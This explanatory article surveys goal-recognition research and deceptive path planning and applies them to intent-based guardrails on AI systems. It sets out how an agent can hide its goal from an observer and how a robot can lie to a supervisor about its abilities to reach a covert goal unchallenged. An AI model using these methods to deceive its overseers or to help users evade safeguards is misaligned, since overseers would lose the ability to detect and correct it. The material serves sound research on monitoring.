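# Recognizing a user's goal when the user is hiding it

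## What it means to infer a goal from behavior

Goal recognition means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions for reaching a goal, have studied it since the 1980s. Its intended uses range from airport surveillance to smart homes for people with cognitive impairments. AI systems that talk with the public now face the same task, because many of them help or refuse people based on what each person appears to want.

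It is hard to infer a person's goal from a request like "find vulnerabilities in my code", an example given in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Suppose two people send it word for word. One maintains a payment program and wants to fix it before the next release. The other has stolen a copy of the program and wants to break into the systems of the shops that run it.

In everyday speech, people mix up goals, plans, intentions and motives, which are different things here. A goal is the state of affairs a person is trying to bring about, such as a repaired program or access to the shops' records. A plan is the sequence of steps that should lead there, and the plans for these two goals share the step of sending the message. An intention is a commitment to carry out the plan. A student who is idly curious about whether the program is safe might send the same message with no commitment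 to do anything with the answer. A motive is the reason for wanting the goal, and it is a poor way to tell people apart because the maintainer and the thief may both want money.

Researchers use these words more loosely. In *What's the Context?* (2021), a survey of the assumptions behind goal recognition, Masters and Vered note that several papers use "plan recognition" and "goal recognition" interchangeably. They prefer to distinguish the two because an observer who has identified the plan also knows the goal, but one who has identified the goal may not know the plan. Many papers also use "intent" to mean the goal. The word has the same meaning in "intent-based guardrail", a safeguard that helps or refuses according to the goal it infers the user to have.

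### The parts of the problem

Planning researchers state the problem with five ingredients. A model of the domain lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state and what each action costs. There is a starting state, and there is a set of candidate goals. The trace is everything the observer sees of the agent, in order, possibly with gaps. Each candidate also has a prior probability, which is how likely the observer took it to be before seeing anything. The output is an updated probability for every candidate, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

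P(goal | trace) = α × P(trace | goal) × P(goal)

Here α is the constant that makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1. The priors are given in the problem, so the main task is to work out the middle term, the likelihood, which is the probability of this trace if the agent has that goal.

Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, describe an agent restacking lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. An observer who sees all six moves, ending with R going on top of E, knows the word is RED. Without the last move, they note, the inference is no longer trivial. Their formal definition also requires the true goal to be among the candidates. An observer who has only those three words as candidates must pick one of them even if the agent is spelling BAD.

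### Whether the agent knows about the observer

Kautz, who helped give the field its first general formalism, credits the standard terms "keyhole recognition" and "intended recognition" to a 1981 paper by Cohen, Perrault and Allen. In keyhole recognition, the agent is unaware of the observer or doesn't care about being observed. In intended recognition, the agent cooperates by making its purpose clear through its behavior, as a driver does with a turn signal. Later authors added obstructed recognition, also called adversarial or deceptive recognition, in which the agent tries to hinder the observer's inference.

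Masters and Vered point out that these labels describe what the observer believes about the agent. An observer who always assumes the keyhole case is a naive observer, whoever the agent actually is.

Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, wrote that earlier work had assumed the agent was not actively hostile to plan recognition. In their example, a computer intruder hides some actions. The observer sees a break-in and later finds the event logs deleted. Their model requires reconnaissance before a break-in, and somebody must have deleted the logs, so at least two actions went unseen. If the observer allows for up to three unseen actions, nine action sequences fit the evidence, and theft and vandalism are equally likely goals.

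This is a fairly mild form of hostility, because the intruder hides steps but every step the observer sees is a real step toward the intruder's goal. Geib and Goldman's method does not account for an intruder who chooses visible steps to mislead the observer.

### Reading a goal from costs

Older recognizers compared an agent's observed actions with a library of known plans, which someone had to write. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) replaced the library with a planner, a program that finds efficient plans for any goal it is given. The method assumes that agents tend to act efficiently, so a goal becomes more probable when the agent's actions are an efficient way to reach it and less probable when they are a detour.

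The planner runs twice for each candidate goal. One run finds the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions in the right order. The other finds the cheapest plan that does not. Subtracting gives the cost difference:

Δ(goal, trace) = cost(goal, with the trace) − cost(goal, without the trace)

A large positive Δ means that an agent with this goal would have gone well out of its way. At zero, the agent could have done equally well by acting otherwise. A negative Δ means that avoiding the observed actions would have cost extra, so the trace is what one would expect from someone with this goal. An exponential rule turns the difference into a ratio of likelihoods:

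P(trace | goal) / P(no such trace | goal) = exp(−βΔ)

The positive number β sets how strongly the observer assumes that the agent is efficient. If β is large, even a small detour on the way to a goal makes that goal seem much less likely to the observer, but this effect nearly disappears as β approaches zero.

Ramírez and Geffner illustrate this with a walk across an 11-by-11 grid with six possible destinations, where straight moves have length 1 and diagonal moves have length √2. The walker does not take a shortest path to any destination. Ramírez and Geffner's earlier method would have failed here because it ruled out every goal for which the observed moves were not optimal. After six steps, the shortest route to one destination is 7 + 3√2 (about 11.2) with the observed moves and 1 + 5√2 (about 8.1) without them, a difference of 3.2. Another destination ranks higher because its difference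 is only 0.8. Neither is the true destination. Three wrong candidates lead until step 3. The true destination is still not in the lead after step 7 and becomes the sole leader only after step 11.

The method was also tested on a simulated computer intruder with 15 possible goals. With a tenth of the actions visible (about two steps of an 18-step attack), the true goal was among those ranked most likely in all 15 test problems, and an average of 1.8 goals tied for that rank. With half the actions visible, the true goal alone ranked most likely. These results are good, but the simulated intruder followed an optimal plan and made no effort to hide, which is about the most favorable case for the method.

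Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017), found a much simpler form for navigation, where an agent moves across a known map. They first replaced the second term, the cost of reaching the goal while avoiding the trace, with the plain cost from start to goal. They proved that this changes nothing unless every cheapest route to a goal runs through the observed points. That exception never came up in their 990 randomly generated test problems.

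The remaining term, the cost of reaching the goal by way of the trace, splits in two: what the agent has spent so far, and the cheapest way on from where it now stands. What the agent has spent so far is the same number whichever goal it has. It cannot affect the order of the candidates, so it drops out, and this is left:

cost(current, goal) − cost(start, goal)

In words, it is how much nearer or farther the goal is than when the agent set out.

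If goals A and B are each 10 steps from the start, and the agent is now 6 steps from A and 8 from B, the differences are 6 − 10 = −4 for A and 8 − 10 = −2 for B. A ranks first because its difference is lower. With equal priors and a weight of exp(−difference) for each goal, A's weight is about 54.6 and B's is about 7.4, so A's probability is about 0.88.

The weighting is an illustration, and even the first decimal of the resulting probabilities should not be relied on. Masters and Sardina prove only that their location-based formula keeps the goals in the same order. Scaling the differences by a β of 0.5 gives A a probability of 0.73, and a β of 2 gives it 0.98. The formula that Masters and Sardina take from Ramírez and Geffner, which flattens large weights, gives A 0.53 from the same two differences, unscaled. In Masters and Sardina's tests on maps of connected rooms, with slightly inefficient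 walkers, the location-based formula reproduced the original probabilities exactly in only 24 to 37 percent of problems. A threshold such as "act at 80 percent" therefore means little until someone has checked the recognizer's probabilities against real outcomes.

The priors matter at least as much. If the observer had started at 1 percent for A and 99 percent for B, the walk that brought A to 88 percent would have brought it to only 7 percent.

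### What the method takes for granted

Masters and Vered count twenty assumptions that goal recognition researchers commonly make, often without stating them. A handful matter most when the agent is a person who is hiding something.

Nearly everyone names rational behavior as an assumption. It means that the agent prefers efficient plans to inefficient ones, and in practice the observer decides what counts as efficient. An agent that judges efficiency differently can look foolish while doing exactly what suits it. Pereira (2020) makes the related criticism in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* that most recognizers assume a complete and correct domain model, which restricts their use in realistic settings.

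The list of goals also has to be complete. The probabilities add up to 1 across the listed goals, so an unlisted goal gets zero and its share is divided among the others. The output doesn't show when this has happened, so a high probability may only mean that the other goals on the list were less likely.

Ramírez and Geffner also point out an approximation in their own method. Their formula compares only the best plan that fits the trace with the best plan that doesn't, rather than adding up all the plans of each kind. If a goal has four equally good plans and the trace fits one of them, the trace should be a third as likely as its absence, but the formula treats the two as equally likely. Masters and Sardina draw a map on which one goal has two optimal routes and another has 3,003, and a step that lies on an optimal route to each counts equally for both. People can pursue most goals in conversation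 in many ways, so this is probably a bigger defect there than on a map.

The formula also doesn't account for dishonest agents, who choose moves for how they look to an observer. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, Masters and Sardina (2019) describe a traveler who criss-crosses an airport terminal to buy a newspaper and a coffee. The observer doesn't have to track these detours, because the entrance and the traveler's current position are enough to rank the boarding gates. But the ranking is then the same for someone who has approached a gate and backed off three times as for someone who walked straight to the same spot. The traveler can also compute the ranking as easily as the observer can, and Masters and Sardina use it to plan misleading routes in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017).

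### From travelers to users

The parts of the problem carry over to a person using an AI system, some more comfortably than others.

| Part | Traveler on a map | User of an AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain model | Places, routes and distances | What people can do with the answers, and how much effort each step takes |
| Start | The entrance | The opening of the conversation, plus whatever the provider knows about the account |
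| Candidate goals | Possible destinations | The harmless and harmful purposes that the requests could serve |
| Trace | Positions, in order | Messages, files and tool use, perhaps across several conversations |
| Priors | How often people go to each destination | How common each purpose is among people who send such requests |

The domain model is the weakest row, because nobody has a map of everything a person might do with a list of software flaws, or a measure of the effort each step takes. Reasoning about effort still partly works. Someone who asks for the flaws and then for patches is acting efficiently if the goal is repair, but is wasting a step if the goal is theft. Inefficiency is weaker evidence in a conversation than on a road, though, because an extra message takes a few seconds and a detour across a city takes an hour. In practice, a language model, or a classifier beside it,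 makes the judgment that the planner makes on a map.

Traces also normally have gaps. A provider sees what a user does with its own system but little of what they do elsewhere, so, like Geib and Goldman's observer, it must guess at the steps it didn't see.

The provider cannot choose which type of recognition it is doing, because all users type into the same text box and a sincere explanation can read exactly like an invented one. Most users are presumably cooperating, and explain what they want because a clearer request gets a better answer. Others have never considered that a system is inferring their purpose. A strategic user knows that the guardrail infers goals and chooses requests accordingly.

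An intent-based guardrail can be seen as a recognizer followed by a decision rule. The recognizer uses the trace to estimate the probability p that the user's goal is harmful. The rule uses p to choose an action, such as helping, refusing, helping in part or asking a question. The simplest version can make two mistakes. It can help a harmful user, which does damage h, or refuse a harmless one, which does damage c. Refusing is the better choice when p × h exceeds (1 − p) × c, which means when p is above c / (c + h). If helping a harmful user is 19 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the threshold is 5 percent. The rule then refuses a user whose trace has raised p from 1 percent to 7 percent, even though 93 in 100 such users are harmless.

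Separating the recognizer from the rule makes it easier to understand what providers do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a program in which vetted security workers meet fewer refusals from the company's classifiers. Even when the text of a request is the same as before, vetting changes the prior for that person, and the provider may also move the threshold. Some recognizers combine the two. Masters and Sardina's 2019 article mentions systems that make a "worst case assumption" by selecting whichever goal would be worst for the observer, so what looks like an estimate of fact includes a judgment about stakes.

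### Suspicion and error rates

A recognizer's output depends on the observer's priors, costs and list of goals, so two observers can watch the same actions and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (2026), a workshop paper by Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, bases its account of suspicion on this. It treats suspicion as the state of an observer who is uncertain about an agent's motive and senses a risk, so actions that alarm one person may look innocuous to another. The paper defines suspicion in terms of motives, but its model computes uncertainty about goals, some of which the observer considers dangerous.

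In a test of the idea, 30 people watched videos of simulated hospital robots, warehouse robots and delivery vehicles and could press a button marked "Suspicious". Participants pressed it in 88 percent of trials when the agent made deceptive detours on its way to a dangerous goal, and in 23 percent when it took the most efficient route to a safe goal.

Those figures can serve as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. For a guardrail, the hit rate is the share of harmful users it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless users it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a guardrail that flags everybody has a perfect hit rate. Lowering the threshold for flagging generally raises both rates.

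The experiment's 88 percent also doesn't reflect how long participants took to flag the deceptive agents. They took about 30 steps on average, compared with 16 for agents that headed directly for danger, and a flag is less useful if it comes after the useful help has been given. The 23 percent may also understate how often observers would wrongly flag real people with harmless purposes, because such people wander and the safe agents in the videos never did.

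The probability that a flagged person has the harmful goal depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all users, or of all requests, that have that goal. Four of the five behaviors in the experiment led toward danger, so around 94 percent of the presses on "Suspicious" were correct. A public AI system probably looks more like the setting of *Detecting and tracking hostile plans in the Hats world*, a virtual world where hostile agents operate covertly within a large and otherwise harmless population. Suppose that 1 user in 1,000 is harmful and that the detector keeps the rates of 88 and 23 percent. Among 100,000 users, it would flag 88 of the 100 harmful ones and about 23,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in 260 would be correct.

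## Plans that mislead an observer who trusts what it sees

An agent that can work out how an observer ranks the possible goals can choose actions that keep its real goal from ranking first. Planning researchers call this deceptive planning, and most of them have studied it on maps, where distances are easy to calculate. Masters and Sardina give the example of a convoy escorting an important passenger to one of five possible destinations, while an observer waits to send an assassin to the right one. The convoy needs a route that keeps the observer from identifying the destination for as long as possible.

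The usual terms come from Bell and Whaley, two theorists of military deception, who distinguished simulation (showing something false) from dissimulation (hiding something real). A convoy simulates by driving toward the wrong town. If the deception works, the observer sends the assassin there. The convoy dissimulates by staying on a road that leads to all five towns, so the observer doesn't know where to send the assassin but may still guess correctly.

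Whaley thought that every deception involves both hiding and showing. In *Extended Goal Recognition*, Masters, Smith and Kirley (2021) give the example of someone who hides coins in a jar and so also shows, by implication, that there is no money in the house. *Beyond the Spell* (2024), a logical analysis of magic tricks, adds that a magician who pretends to pass a coin from the right hand to the left also hides that it is still in the right hand, but only if the spectators believe the pretense.

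### When a step counts as deceptive

Masters and Sardina define these ideas using the probabilities the observer assigns to the candidate goals after each step. A step is truthful if it leaves the real goal more probable than every other candidate. Otherwise it is deceptive, even if the real goal is tied for most probable. Dissimulation occurs at every deceptive step, but simulation occurs only when a false goal is more probable than the real one. The size of the simulation is the false goal's lead over the real one. For example, if the observer assigns 0.5 to a false goal and 0.3 to the real one, the simulation is 0.2.

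These definitions don't depend on what the agent intends, so even a traveler with nothing to hide takes steps that count as deceptive whenever the road ahead leads to several places.

The last deceptive point on a path is the point after which the real goal looks most likely to the observer for the rest of the way. A path is strongly deceptive if every step up to that point is deceptive, and weakly deceptive if the real goal looks most likely at some earlier step but later does not. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes a "switching" strategy in which a robot repeatedly picks a goal at random, sometimes the real one, and moves as if toward it. This strategy would often produce weakly deceptive paths. An observer who acts as soon as any goal looks most likely might catch such a robot early.

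An agent wants its last deceptive point to come late, but counting steps is a poor way to measure lateness. Suppose that one path stops being deceptive at step 312 with 200 steps to go, and another at step 203 with 10 to go. The path with the lower number leaves the observer much less time to react. An agent could also push the count up forever by walking in circles around a false goal. Masters and Sardina therefore measure path completion:

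path completion = cost(start, goal) − cost(current, goal)

This is the part of the necessary journey that the agent no longer has to make, however much it has wandered.

### How close an agent can get

Masters and Sardina's location-based formula ranks goals by cost(current, goal) − cost(start, goal), lowest first. With this formula, one can calculate how close an agent can get to its real goal before that goal must rank first.

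Let a be the cost from the start to the real goal, b the cost from the start to a false goal, and c the cost between the two goals. Suppose the agent is on a cheapest route between the goals, at cost r from the real one and therefore c − r from the false one. The goals are equally probable when their differences are equal:

r − a = (c − r) − b

Solving for r gives

r = (c + a − b) / 2

Masters and Sardina call this distance the radius of maximum probability. If both goals are 10 steps from the start and 6 steps from each other, the radius is (6 + 10 − 10) / 2 = 3 steps.

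For example, these numbers fit a road that forks after 7 steps, with a goal 3 steps along each branch. Each step before the fork brings the agent one step closer to both goals, so they stay tied. At the fork, both differences are 3 − 10 = −7. One step down the real branch, the real goal has a difference of −8 and the false goal has −6, so the real goal ranks first. The real goal therefore stays hidden until 3 steps remain, which gives a path completion of 7 out of 10.

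Visiting the false goal first doesn't improve on this. The agent could walk 10 steps to the false goal and then 6 steps to the real one. At the false goal, the differences would be −10 for the false goal and −4 for the real one, so the observer would clearly favor the wrong goal. But the agent has to come back through the fork, 3 steps from the real goal, where the two goals are tied again. The deception lasts 13 steps instead of 7 but ends no closer to the real goal.

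No path on any map does better against this observer, provided that travel costs the same in both directions. Suppose the agent is at cost d from the real goal. The false goal must be at least c − d away, because otherwise travelling between the goals through the agent's position would cost less than c, the lowest possible cost between them. So the false goal's difference is at least c − d − b, and the real goal's is d − a. The real goal's difference is lower whenever d is less than (c + a − b) / 2, regardless of the route the agent took to its position.

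With several false goals, the agent can use whichever gives the smallest radius, because one false goal is enough to keep the real goal from looking most likely. A real map may have no location at exactly the right distance. The formula then gives a lower bound, and the real goal may start to look most likely slightly earlier.

The radius depends heavily on where the false goal is. If the real goal is still 10 steps from the start and the goals are still 6 steps apart, but the false goal is 14 steps from the start, the radius shrinks to 1. If the false goal is 16 steps from the start, directly beyond the real one, the radius is 0. The two goals are then tied even when the agent reaches the real one, and the observer learns which is real only because the agent stops there. A false goal on the way to the real one is much less useful. If it is 4 steps from the start, the radius is 6, so the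 agent reveals its real goal as soon as it walks past the false one.

A guardrail would have the same difficulty when a harmful goal is a step toward a harmless one. For example, someone who wants to repair a program has to find its flaws first, and a thief may need to do little more than find them.

### What it costs to hide

Masters and Sardina tested several kinds of path on 50 problems set on video game maps, adding three false goals at random locations to each problem. They checked whether each path was deceptive at various points before it reached the radius, beyond which every path is truthful.

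| Path | Mean cost | Deceptive after 10% of the stretch | After 50% | After 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary shortest path | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 22% |
| To a false goal, then to the real one | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shortest path through a point at the edge of the radius | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 62% |
| The same, but favoring the false goal where there is a choice of routes | 245.6 | 90% | 72% | 68% |
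| Cheapest path through that point with no truthful step before it | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Going to a false goal first deceived the observer completely, but made the path 74 percent longer than the shortest one possible. The shortest fully deceptive path added only 15 percent. I would not have expected so small an increase, and it goes against the common picture of a deceiver who takes long detours.

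These paths took about 6,800 times as long to compute as the shortest ones, mainly because the program calculated the observer's probabilities during the search. For a familiar map, an agent could calculate those probabilities once in advance.

The ordinary shortest paths involve no attempt to deceive, but a tenth of the way to the radius, 78 percent of them were deceptive in the formal sense. Random guessing among the four candidates would be wrong 75 percent of the time, so an observer watching the path had learned almost nothing by then. An uninformative start is therefore normal and is poor evidence that an agent is hiding something.

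### Deception in other kinds of task

*Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to tasks such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. Several of its strategies use landmarks, facts that must become true at some point in every plan for a goal. If the goal is inside a locked room, having the key is a landmark. An agent can start with the landmarks that its real goal shares with a false one, or it can complete the false goal that shares the most landmarks with the real goal and then pursue the real one. Other strategies pass through a centroid, a state with the lowest average distance to the candidate goals.

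The experiment used 10 problems in each of three domains, with three candidate goals per problem, and tested the plans against two recognizers, one of which also took landmarks into account. The table gives the share of each plan during which the recognizer failed to rank the real goal first.

| Domain | Plan | Mean cost | Basic recognizer | Recognizer with landmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
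| Grid with keys and locks | Cheapest | 6.8 | 72% | 31% |
| Grid with keys and locks | False goal first | 14.0 | 92% | 83% |
| Stacking blocks | Cheapest | 8.0 | 54% | 33% |
| Stacking blocks | False goal first | 17.7 | 87% | 79% |
| Deliveries | Cheapest | 13.7 | 44% | 40% |
| Deliveries | False goal first | 21.3 | 90% | 91% |

So heading for a false goal also works well outside navigation, although it roughly doubled the plan's cost in two of the domains and raised it by 55 percent in the third. Lower-cost plans generally hid less. In the delivery problems, one of the centroid strategies cost 34 percent more than the lowest-cost plan and kept the real goal from ranking first for 65 percent of the plan with one recognizer and 56 percent with the other. Price and colleagues did not look for the lowest-cost fully deceptive plan, so it is unclear whether anything like the 15 percent figure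 holds in these domains. The problems were also small, with lowest-cost plans of about 7 to 14 actions.

Price and colleagues disagree with Masters and Sardina about what deception is. They call an action truthful if it could be the first step of an optimal plan from the current state to the real goal. An ambiguous action can be truthful in this sense, and they argue that an observer who correctly believes the real goal is one of several holds no false belief. Their definition also has the advantage of not depending on any particular recognizer.

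This definition fits ordinary usage better, but it is less useful to an observer that must make a decision. By this definition, the most efficient plans in the grid contain no deception, yet the basic recognizer failed to rank the real goal first for 72 percent of their length. Only about 27 percent of the actions in the false-goal-first plans count as deceptive, because every efficient step from the false goal back to the real one is truthful, but the recognizers were wrong for far longer than that. A guardrail that can't identify a harmful goal has much the same problem whether the user has misled it or merely given it too little information.

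### Whether people fall for it

Results obtained against a mathematical model of an observer may not carry over to people. In *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2022) designed misleading paths using a model that let them adjust how efficiently the observer expects the agent to travel. A modest deviation can mislead an observer that expects very efficient travel, but the agent has to go closer to the false goal if the observer expects more waste. The agent cannot mislead an observer that expects nearly random movement, but that observer also learns nothing from watching, so the agent may as well take the shortest path.

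Savas and colleagues tested their paths on 320 people recruited online. Each person saw part of one path across a 9-by-9 grid with obstacles and two possible goals, then guessed the goal and rated their confidence. There were four kinds of path, cut off at 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of their length, and 20 people saw each combination. Their paths caused wrong guesses about ten times as often as the shortest path and twice as often as paths from an earlier method for robot motion, which improves a path by small local changes. Masters and Sardina's strategy of visiting a false goal first also did significantly better than either. Both successful strategies misled people up to about the halfway point.

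The false-goal-first strategy did worse in a second study, with 240 people and four possible goals. Savas and colleagues had it visit the false goal nearest to the real one, which on this map produced the shortest path. Their own paths misled people significantly more often. This test was somewhat unfair to the strategy, since the radius formula also depends on how far each false goal is from the start and might have selected a different one. Their paths did not differ significantly from the robot-motion paths on people's first guesses. But when people also named a second most likely goal, the real goal was missing from both guesses more often with Savas and colleagues' paths.

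People do fall for misleading paths, but not always in the way the formula predicts. Masters and Sardina expected that a person who sees an agent reach a false goal and keep walking would know immediately that it was not the destination. The location-based recognizer ignores the route, so it stays wrong until the agent gets back to the edge of the radius. They suspected that a direct but ambiguous path might fool people for longer. Savas and colleagues left ambiguous paths out of their studies because earlier research had found exaggerated ones more deceptive, so their results don't show whether this is true.

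In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) showed people ambiguous paths. The 69 participants were less accurate overall than a naive recognizer, even when the path was honest, and did little better than chance after seeing a quarter of the path. The comparison is less direct because the participants knew that the agent might be deceiving them. People also have biases that the recognizer's formula lacks. In *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation*, a study of teams that split up among several destinations, Chen, Savas and colleagues (2022) found that participants favored goals close to the starting point.

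Magicians fool audiences who expect a trick and could, in principle, see every movement. Masters and colleagues point out that this contradicts a common assumption among planning researchers, that deception requires an observer who is unsuspecting or can't see everything. People attend to little of what is in front of them, quickly forget whatever seems irrelevant, and tend to stick with their first interpretation. In one trick, a magician throws a ball into the air twice and then only pretends to throw it. Most people report seeing the ball leave the magician's hand the third time.

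Masters and colleagues built these weaknesses into a recognizer. It registers one event at a time, its memory decays, it uses each conclusion as the prior for the next, and its confidence increases when a prediction seems to come true. Their example is a board game in which a player secretly tries to connect two of five points with red tokens. After two turns, a standard recognizer gave the real pair a probability of 0.21, the highest of the six pairs considered. The humanlike recognizer gave the real pair 0.16 and a false pair 0.30.

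This is a worked example, and the model had not yet been tested in a formal experiment. Still, the example suggests that the standard formula probably underestimates human observers on a simple map, where anyone can see an agent walk past a false goal, and overestimates them when a lot is happening at once.

### Explaining a detour away

On a map, the agent controls only the trace. In *Mental Model-based Generation of Lies for Insider Threat Modeling*, Cates and Sreedharan (2026) consider an agent that can also lie about the domain. A supervisor has assigned the agent a goal, but it secretly has another. The supervisor expects the optimal plan for the assigned goal and will intervene if the agent departs from it, but intervening takes a certain number of steps.

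The agent's plan therefore begins like an optimal plan for the assigned goal and ends with a dash to the covert goal that is too short for the supervisor to interrupt. If the optimal plan doesn't pass close enough to the covert goal, the agent needs an excuse for taking another route. In Cates and Sreedharan's example, the supervisor expects a robot to reach its assigned goal with two diagonal moves. The robot claims that it can't move diagonally, so a longer route that passes near the covert goal looks like the best one available.

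Their algorithm searches for the smallest set of lies that makes such a plan possible. When goals were placed randomly on small grids, the agent often needed no lies. The average number of lies rose from 0.17 when the covert goal was one step from the expected path to 1.0 when it was four steps away.

In a preliminary study, 42 people played the supervisor. They knew the robot was supposed to take the shortest path, and their job was to stop it if it did anything unexpected. When the robot took a longer route without explaining why, 16 of 21 people stopped it before it reached the covert goal. When it gave a false explanation, only 1 of 21 did.

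The difference is very large for such a small study, but the setting favored the deceptive agent. The algorithm assumes the supervisor believes whatever the agent says, and it treats all lies as equally believable. A supervisor who could check whether the robot was really unable to move diagonally might do much better.

The study is closer than the map experiments to a conversation with an AI system, because users routinely explain their circumstances. What a user has said about their job, tools or earlier attempts can make the same request look like a pointless detour or a sensible next step. If a guardrail relies on that explanation, the user is supplying part of its domain model.

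### A trusting observer and a visible arrival

The guarantee about the radius holds only for the observer that Masters and Sardina assume, who is naive and expects efficient behavior. They consider this assumption reasonable for a first or only encounter, but note that an observer who met the same agent repeatedly would probably adapt. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) still models the adversary as a passive observer who expects optimal paths. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, however, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who learns.

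The other limit is on the agent. When the observer can see everything, every path eventually reveals the agent's real goal, because the agent arrives there and stays. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) likewise notes that to deceive such an observer completely, the agent would have to end its plan at a false goal and so fail to achieve its real one. Deception on a map can therefore only delay recognition. That may be enough, since an observer who needs five steps to respond gets no benefit from recognizing the goal when three remain.

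A provider often doesn't see the arrival. Its trace may end with the conversation, while theft and repair still fit it equally well.

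## Traces that fit several goals

A convoy on an open map can only delay recognition, but some goals stay hidden even after the agent has achieved them. A crowd can watch a voter drop a folded ballot into the box and never learn whom the voter chose, because ballots for every candidate look the same from outside. This hides the voter's choice without misleading anyone.

Waiting doesn't help the crowd, because nothing that happens later in the polling station separates one vote from another.

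### Different actions, same observation

An agent can also bring this about on purpose. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, consider an observer who knows the starting state, the possible actions and the candidate goals, but doesn't see the actions themselves. Each time the agent acts, the observer receives an observation, which depends on the action and the state it leads to:

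O(action, resulting state) = observation

This observation function is many-to-one. A given action with a given result always produces the same observation, but several other actions may produce it too.

The observer keeps a set of all the states the world could be in. Kulkarni and colleagues call this set a belief, although it contains no probabilities. To update it, the observer takes each state in the set, tries every action that is possible there, and keeps the result if that action would have produced the observation that just arrived:

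new set = every state s′ that some action a can reach from a state in the old set, where O(a, s′) is the observation received

A k-ambiguous plan achieves the real goal while leaving at least k candidate goals possible in the observer's final set of states. A goal is possible if at least one state in the set satisfies it. The real goal is always one of the possible goals because the set always contains the true state. The observer receives the whole trace after the agent has finished, so no later step can reveal the goal.

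Kulkarni and colleagues illustrate this with four blocks in a tower: B on C, C on A, and A on D. A sensor shows whether the agent is lifting a block or setting it down, and whether it does so on the table or on another block, but not which block. The agent wants A on B, and the other two candidate goals are B on C and D on C. Each row of the table shows a lift and a placement from a short plan for this problem, assuming the observer knows how the tower looked at the start.

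| Agent's move | What the sensor shows | Arrangements still possible | Candidate goals still possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B to the table | Off a block, onto the table | 1 | None yet |
| C to the table | Off a block, onto the table | 1 | None yet |
| A onto B | Off a block, onto a block | 3 | A on B |
| C onto D | Off the table, onto a block | 12 | A on B, B on C, D on C |

The first three rows are the shortest plan, and they reveal the goal. The sensor hides which block moves, but only one block at a time can come off the tower, so the observer can infer which one moved. After the third move, A could be on B, on C or back on D, and only one of these arrangements satisfies a candidate goal. Moving one more block, which the agent has no other reason to do, makes all three goals possible.

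The plan that Kulkarni and colleagues' program found has 12 actions instead of these eight. The four extra actions are picking up C and putting it back, then doing the same with D. The researchers call such actions "time-wasting", and here they don't add ambiguity, because the observer's set is the same afterwards.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* notes that finer observations make a goal harder, and sometimes impossible, to hide. Kulkarni and colleagues give a 12-action plan for a sensor that identifies the block in the agent's hand. They present it as keeping all three goals possible, but the plan never moves block D. An observer who knows the starting arrangement can therefore rule out the goal of putting D on C, which leaves two possible goals.

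A bigger problem with counting goals this way is that a possible goal may not be plausible. B was on C from the start, so an agent who wanted it there didn't have to do anything. An agent who wanted A on B could have stopped after six actions, while one who wanted D on C would have needed all eight. Ramírez and Geffner's recognizer, which makes this kind of comparison, would rank D on C first and practically rule out B on C. The eight-action plan still works against that observer, but because it has one good decoy, so the value of k overstates how much the plan hides.

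The agent can sometimes influence the sensor as well. In a demonstration by Kulkarni and colleagues, a kitchen robot has to add sugar to a cup without letting a person know whether it is adding sugar or salt. It asks the person to stir something, and while they are busy it takes sugar from an unlabeled container. The person learns only that the robot picked up an ingredient and poured it.

Ambiguity also depends on what the observer knows. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) describes a truck that has to deliver two particular packages out of four. Two are at factory A and two are at factory B. One observer has barcode data that show which factory a package came from, and another can't tell the packages apart. If the truck delivers both packages from A, the first observer knows exactly which two they are, while the second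 still has six possible pairs to consider. A provider that can link a conversation to an account's history is in a similar position to the first observer, and requests that are ambiguous on their own may be clear to it.

### Staying ambiguous for as long as possible

A k-ambiguous plan can require a lot of wasted effort, and finding one can be very hard. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2016), in *Privacy Preserving Plans in Partially Observable Environments*, propose a weaker requirement. Their agent takes an optimal route to its goal, or one within a fixed margin of optimal, and tries to keep the goal ambiguous for as many steps as it can. The maximum number of steps an agent can take before its goal must become clear is the environment's worst-case distinctiveness.

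An observer's sensors can be noisy, so one action may produce any of several observations, and they can miss some actions altogether. A trace is ambiguous if an agent pursuing another goal could also have produced it. Keren and colleagues prove that, for agents that act optimally, every plan that stays ambiguous for the maximum time has the same number of steps left when the ambiguity ends. The agent therefore doesn't have to choose between staying hidden longest and being closest to its goal when the observer recognizes that goal.

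They also prove that making a sensor finer never increases worst-case distinctiveness. A phone owner who turns off GPS, so that the network can locate the phone only by cell, may be able to hide a destination for longer, but the phone's navigation will be worse.

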